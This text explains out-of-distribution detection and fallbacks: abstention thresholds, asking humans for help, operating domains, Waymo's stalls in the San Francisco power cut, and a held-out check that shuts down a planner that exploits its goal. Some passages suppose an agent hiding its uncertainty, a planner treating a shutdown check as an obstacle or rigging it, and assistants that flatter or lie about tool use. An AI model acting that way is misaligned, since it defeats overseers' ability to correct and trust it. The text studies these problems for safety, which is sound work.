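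T3 also failed on a test that paired safe answers with nearly identical harmful ones, sometimes differing by a single word. Both answers might contain profanity, and neither T3 nor any competing system did much better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues blame the collection of supposedly safe answers, which contained so much toxic text that harmful answers looked normal. With a clean collection, T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 on harmful requests disguised as students' questions. The researchers recommend a second system that reasons about intent for cases near the boundary between safe and harmful. That seems necessary, because a harmful request can be phrased as ordinarily as a harmless one, which is the overlap in Fang and colleagues' theorem.

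### Unfamiliar inputs with known answers

Like the Swahili conversations, inputs to a prediction model can be unfamiliar but harmless. Rocha and colleagues hold that only a model that computes the true rule extrapolates exactly. They designed an experiment in which the correct answers for distant inputs already appear in the training data. The function was $\sin(x^2+y^2)$, known as a radial chirp because its waves get closer together with distance from the centre. They trained models on 1,200 points at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the centre, and tested them on points between 2.2 and 4.

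The answer depends only on $u=x^2+y^2$, which runs from 1 to 4.84 in the training data. The sine function repeats every $2\pi$, so a point with $u=7.5$ has the same answer as one with $u=7.5-2\pi\approx1.22$, which lies inside the training range. Someone who knows that the rule repeats this way can use the training data to work out the answers to 56.3% of the distant test points. These points lie in two rings, at distances of about 2.7 to 3.3 and 3.7 to 4 from the origin, and don't include the points just outside the training region.

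A detector based on distance therefore wrongly rates the settled points as more uncertain than the unsettled ones. The settled points were on average 1.16 from the nearest training example, compared with 0.82 for the unsettled ones. Six neural networks also disagreed with each other more about the settled points. Distance and disagreement had AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.67 in the wrong direction.

Rocha and colleagues describe the alarms on settled points as false. They are false for a system that has found the rule, but not for the six networks, whose average error was above 4 on both groups of points even though the true answers always lie between $-1$ and 1. An alarm was therefore appropriate for the networks everywhere outside the training region. The networks' disagreement was less than a quarter of their error, so it greatly understated how wrong they were. Whether an unfamiliar input is dangerous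 depends on the model handling it, and a score based only on the training data does not take the model into account.

A search through combinations of mathematical operations found the rule, with an error of about $10^{-16}$ on the settled points, but people had included the sine function among the operations. Without sine, the search returned a wrong formula, recognisable only by its poor fit to the training data.

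### Familiar inputs on which the model fails

The opposite case is more dangerous because the detector doesn't flag the problem. In one MOOD conversation, a user asks an assistant to order a pizza, and it calls a function that calculates mortgage payments. Nearly every token is ordinary, including those that format the call, so the conversation's average perplexity is ordinary too. Suppose a conversation has 400 tokens, and an ordinary token carries 3 bits of surprise. If four tokens reveal the mistake at 10 bits each, the average rises only to 3.07 bits. If the conversation instead contains a flattering answer with 100 slightly odd tokens at 5 bits each, the average rises to 3.5 bits. This is probably why perplexity helped detect flattery but not lies about tools.

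A model can also fail on inputs that are common in its training data. For example, high average accuracy can hide its errors on a small group. A detector may not flag these inputs, because the training data contained thousands like them.

Some shifts change the right answers without changing the inputs. Instacart's model, for example, received questions about the same shops and products, but many of the right answers had changed. If the distribution of inputs stays exactly the same, so does the distribution of any score computed from them, and the detector raises no more alarms than before. Instacart can detect such a change only by checking predictions against what shoppers find on the shelves.

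## Choosing what the system does when an input is unfamiliar

When a detector flags an input as unfamiliar, the system needs an alternative to its normal response. The simplest is abstention, which means declining to answer or act, usually so that a person can take over.

### When abstaining pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining scores 0. A model that is right with probability $p$ earns on average

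$$p-4(1-p)=5p-4$$

by answering, which is positive only if $p$ is above 80%. At 70% confidence, answering loses half a point on average, so the model should abstain. If a wrong answer cost 99 points, the threshold would be 99%.

Abstaining often has a cost too. If a right answer gains $G$, a wrong one costs $H$ and abstaining costs $S$, answering pays when

$$p>\frac{H-S}{G+H}.$$

With the same rewards as before and $S=2$, the threshold falls from 80% to 40%. If the penalty for abstaining is as large as the penalty for a wrong answer, the model should always answer.

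The rule works only if $p$ is the model's real chance of being right. Plaut and two collaborators compared 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In models fine-tuned for chat, the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer didn't match how often it was right, and the mismatch was no smaller in more capable models. But answers with a higher probability were still more likely to be right, especially in capable models. Engineers can therefore measure which assigned probability corresponds to 80% accuracy and use that as the threshold. They usually have to measure this on familiar questions, so the threshold may be wrong for unfamiliar ones.

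### Making caution the default

Kang and colleagues made networks abstain without a separate detector. They trained the networks to predict the reward for each possible action, including abstaining, and then chose the action with the highest prediction. The method relies on their observation that a network's outputs often drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar.

Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a right answer earns 1 while a wrong one earns $-4$. A fixed answer is right a tenth of the time, so its average reward is $0.1\times1+0.9\times(-4)=-3.5$. Abstaining always earns 0. A network that ignores its input and minimises squared error therefore predicts $-3.5$ for every class and 0 for abstaining, so it abstains. An ordinary classifier whose output drifts to a constant still picks a class, because abstaining was never the right label in its training data.

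Kang and colleagues tested this on four image datasets. On familiar images, both kinds of network earned similar rewards. As the images became less familiar, the reward-predicting network abstained more often and increasingly outperformed the ordinary classifier, which never abstained. It also came fairly close to a policy with the best possible confidence threshold, calibrated on the unfamiliar images themselves. However, a classifier that abstained below 80% confidence would have been a fairer baseline. The team says their method is probably no better than the best existing ones.

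The method fails when the network's outputs don't drift to its constant, as with adversarial inputs, and they tested it only on single decisions. It also depends on how common each class is. In the earlier example, where 99% of training scans show healthy patients, always answering "healthy" gets an average reward of $0.99-0.04=0.95$, so a network that drifts to its constant wouldn't abstain. Engineers would have to set the penalty for a wrong "healthy" above 99 to make abstention the default.

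### Asking for help

In some unfamiliar situations, the training data can't determine what the system should do. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on a surface that held only mugs and ingredients. In use, it finds a vase in the way. Its training data is consistent with breaking the vase being bad, good, or unimportant.

Plaut's 2026 research agenda proposes that an agent should detect when it is unsure and ask a person for help. Constant human supervision would also catch the mistake with the vase, but there are too few people to watch every system, and they may react too slowly. A supervising AI system could misjudge the vase in the same way as the robot. An agent that asks only when it is unsure needs much less of people's time, but it must have something safe to do until the answer arrives, such as keeping still.

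Plaut and collaborators tested letting an agent ask for help in CoinRun, the game in which an agent learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. Once the agent asked, an expert played the rest of the level. Several sophisticated out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors did no better than deciding at random, at the start of a level, whether to ask. The coin is small, so moving it was a subtle change, and the agent was as confident as before when it ran past the coin.

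One of the two best methods ignored the screen and asked for help with a fixed probability at every step. At 1% per step, an agent that finishes in 50 steps asks in about 39% of levels, while one that is still playing after 500 steps has almost certainly asked. The method works because agents that miss the coin take longer, and because running to the wall does no harm. An agent with a harmful goal could do the damage before it asked. (The other good method asked whenever the agent's most probable action had a low probability.)

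The researchers had no expert to take over from language-model agents, so they told the agents they could quit. They ran 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with software tools, and another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Just mentioning the option raised safety by 0.17 on average. Detailed instructions, such as telling agents to quit if harm couldn't be ruled out, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. That is a large benefit for a few sentences of text, but the test doesn't show whether quitting itself helped or whether any reminder about safety would have worked as well.

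Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent might hide its uncertainty. He intends the approach for use in training, to produce agents that are unsure of their objective and so have a reason to ask. It isn't meant to catch an agent that is already deceiving people.

### Guarantees when mistakes are permanent

Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees try every action and learn from the results. Plaut's "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why this can fail. An agent has two buttons, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can't find out which is which without pressing one, and it can't undo that choice.

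Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the agent consult a mentor. If $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet, the agent's overall chance is the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t.$$

A small risk at each step adds up. An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

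They prove that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking the mentor constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. This is because the mentor's choices may follow no learnable pattern, so earlier answers don't help with new situations. But if standard algorithms could learn the mentor's choices in a setting where mistakes are harmless, the agent can learn them safely by asking. Over time, it does nearly as well as the mentor and asks about a shrinking share of its decisions. For example, if the number of questions grew with the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in a million.

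In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts on its own when a situation is close to one it has already asked a mentor about, and otherwise asks the mentor. It learns only from the mentor's answers and never observes rewards, because it can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was.

These guarantees depend on the mentor, who must be available whenever the agent asks. The agent also learns to do about as well as the mentor, so if the mentor is careless, the agent will be too. The other main assumption is that what the agent learns in one situation applies to similar ones, though less reliably the more they differ. Plaut gives the example of spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3.1 mm usually carries about the same cancer risk as one of 3 mm, but if the risk jumped between those sizes, an agent that compared only sizes would wrongly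 treat the two as alike. The algorithm also has to measure similarity perfectly, which no real detector does.

Liaw and Plaut proved a similar result in 2026 for an agent with no mentor, which can either act or fall back on a safe action that earns nothing. They assume that acting earns a positive reward in fully familiar situations and that the reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. If acting earns 1 in a familiar situation and the reward can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance from it, then acting earns at least 0 up to a distance of 0.5 and loses at most 1 at a distance of 1. The agent can therefore explore slightly unfamiliar situations with a known limit on its losses, and abstain in more unfamiliar ones. The proof requires that situations arrive as independent draws from one distribution, so it doesn't cover an agent whose actions affect which situations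 it meets next.

### Limits set in advance

Engineers can also decide beforehand the conditions in which a system may run, known as its operational design domain. For a driverless car, these cover areas, types of road and weather. This is a practical version of the rule that nobody should knowingly use a model outside its training distribution.

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves each company's domain. The domain of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has both grown and shrunk. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that in August 2026 the commission approved an updated passenger safety plan for a larger area and a new vehicle that the DMV had already approved. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that in November the company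 had to stop driving on the state's freeways after what it called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101. Roadworks can appear overnight on a road that is already in the domain. Banning all freeway driving avoids that danger, but also rules out many miles on which the cars had no trouble.

A car also needs a fallback for when it can't continue. It should reach a stable, reasonably safe state, such as being parked at the roadside, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has been urging for four years that SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, should set a minimum for how safe this state must be. He says that a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote help, when a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in level 3, which relies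 on a person to take over, rather than the more automated level 4.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in these requests created a backlog.

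Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the state regulator. The first signals went dark around noon, and the cars had no notable problems for some hours. Requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted, under the regulator's definition, as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Workers retrieved the car in the rest, at most 63 cases. The 1,593 stops include some with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

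The figures don't measure how much harm a stop did. Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo's filing mentions two cars that emergency workers had to move themselves. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company had earlier told the regulator of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles.

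A queue like this can form suddenly. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. At 18 requests a minute, few cars wait long. If requests rise by a third, to 24 a minute, the queue grows by four cars every minute. After half an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait six minutes.

Waymo has about 70 such workers on duty at any time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) put the fleet at more than 2,500 vehicles, or at least 36 per worker. That many workers may be enough when cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons, but the power cut meant that hundreds of cars needed help at once for the same reason. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks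 early in its deployment and that they worked in smaller outages. The fallback had therefore been shown to work only under much lower demand, and the increase in demand was itself a distribution shift.

CBS News reported that the cars stalled because they lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, whereas Waymo blames the number of requests. Both may have contributed, but more staff would help only with the requests. Smith also noticed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing them could require moving particular cars first.

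Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in its cars' requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that the cars send fewer requests. These are sensible fixes for power cuts, but they wouldn't necessarily help in an earthquake. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof of readiness for one. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that the mayor had contacted the state about Waymo's cars making a holiday traffic jam worse.

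### Stopping when a plan exploits its goal

A planning agent also needs a safeguard because its search tends to pick plans that exploit errors in how they are scored. *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, an online post, proposes a check modelled on the held-out test set. People describe what they want in several overlapping ways, give the planner some of these descriptions as its target, and hold back the rest. The system stops if the finished plan doesn't satisfy the held-back descriptions. If the plan does satisfy them, that is good evidence that it does what people meant, since the planner wasn't trying to satisfy those descriptions.

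In the post's example, the target is hot coffee on the user's desk within five minutes. Three of the held-back descriptions are that nobody makes loud noises, that spending stays roughly normal, and that the number of visitors to the building doesn't change. A plan to order from twelve cafés, in case eleven are late, would meet the target but fail the checks on spending and visitors.

The check offers much less protection if people repeat the search until a plan passes. In the earlier example of search, the highest-scoring of 500 plans was harmful 99% of the time. If the check catches 90% of harmful plans and passes every good one, the system stops in about 89% of runs and does harm in about 10%. But if engineers keep generating new sets of 500 plans until the highest-scoring one passes, the plan they end up with is harmful about 94% of the time. When a plan fails the check, people should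 therefore correct the target instead of trying again.

A planner that knows about the check may treat it as an obstacle. The post proposes giving the agent a conditional goal, which is to pursue the target if it is correctly specified and shut down otherwise. To find out whether it is, the agent simulates a planner that doesn't know about the check and tests the resulting plan. The agent should want an accurate result because it needs one to decide what to do, as a patient does with a medical test. A commenter objected that knowing the true result is useful only to an agent that already wants what people want. As a backstop, the post suggests making shutdown more valuable than pursuing the target, so that an agent that rigs the test will make the plan fail. Such an agent would be safe but might never do its task. Nobody has tested the scheme, and its author expected readers to find fatal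 flaws.

### What caution costs

Caution can block useful new ideas. Another commenter argued that a clever solution and an exploit differ only in whether people like the result. The author replied that the check is harmless if it covers only what people really want, but some of the coffee checks describe only what people expect. One requires the agent to boil the water in the kitchen kettle, which would rule out serving fresh coffee from a flask.

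A planner can subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each plan's score. Suppose a routine plan has an expected value of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and a new plan has an expected value of 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If the penalty is five standard deviations, the routine plan scores 5 and the new one scores 0, so the planner chooses the routine plan. If a small, safe trial reduced the new plan's standard deviation to 1 and left its expected value at 20, the new plan would score 15 and the planner would choose it. This method allows the planner to adopt new plans, but it requires accurate estimates of uncertainty, which are hard to get far from the training data.

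Referring unfamiliar inputs to people takes their time and attention. At two minutes per alarm, checking the 5,090 alarms from the detector described earlier would take about 170 hours. People who find that 98% of alarms are false may also start approving everything without looking.

In some tasks, stopping is dangerous. A surgical robot can't safely stop with an artery open, and a software agent that quits halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. Such systems should ask before they begin a step they can't safely interrupt.

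The fallback can also fail for the same reason as the model it replaces. A car that pulls over has to find a safe place to stop, perhaps with the same cameras and the same network that it uses for driving. If the main system and the fallback each fail in 1% of situations, and their failures are independent, both fail in one situation in 10,000. If they fail in the same situations, such as heavy snow, both fail in one in 100. A fallback is therefore more trustworthy if it is simple, doesn't depend on the same learned model, and has passed tests in the conditions that would trigger it.

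Abstention suits tasks such as reading a routine X-ray, where a doctor can look at the film later and waiting does little harm. Asking for help is better when the system must act soon and a competent person can answer in time, but the operator needs enough staff for a day when many systems request help at once. An operational design domain works for conditions that people can name and a system can recognise before it starts, such as snow or a type of road. A held-out check suits a planner if people can examine its whole plan before it acts. If stopping midway is dangerous and nobody can answer quickly, the operator should withdraw the system at the first signs of trouble. In San Francisco, those signs came around noon, five hours before the requests piled up, and the operator could probably still have parked the cars easily then.
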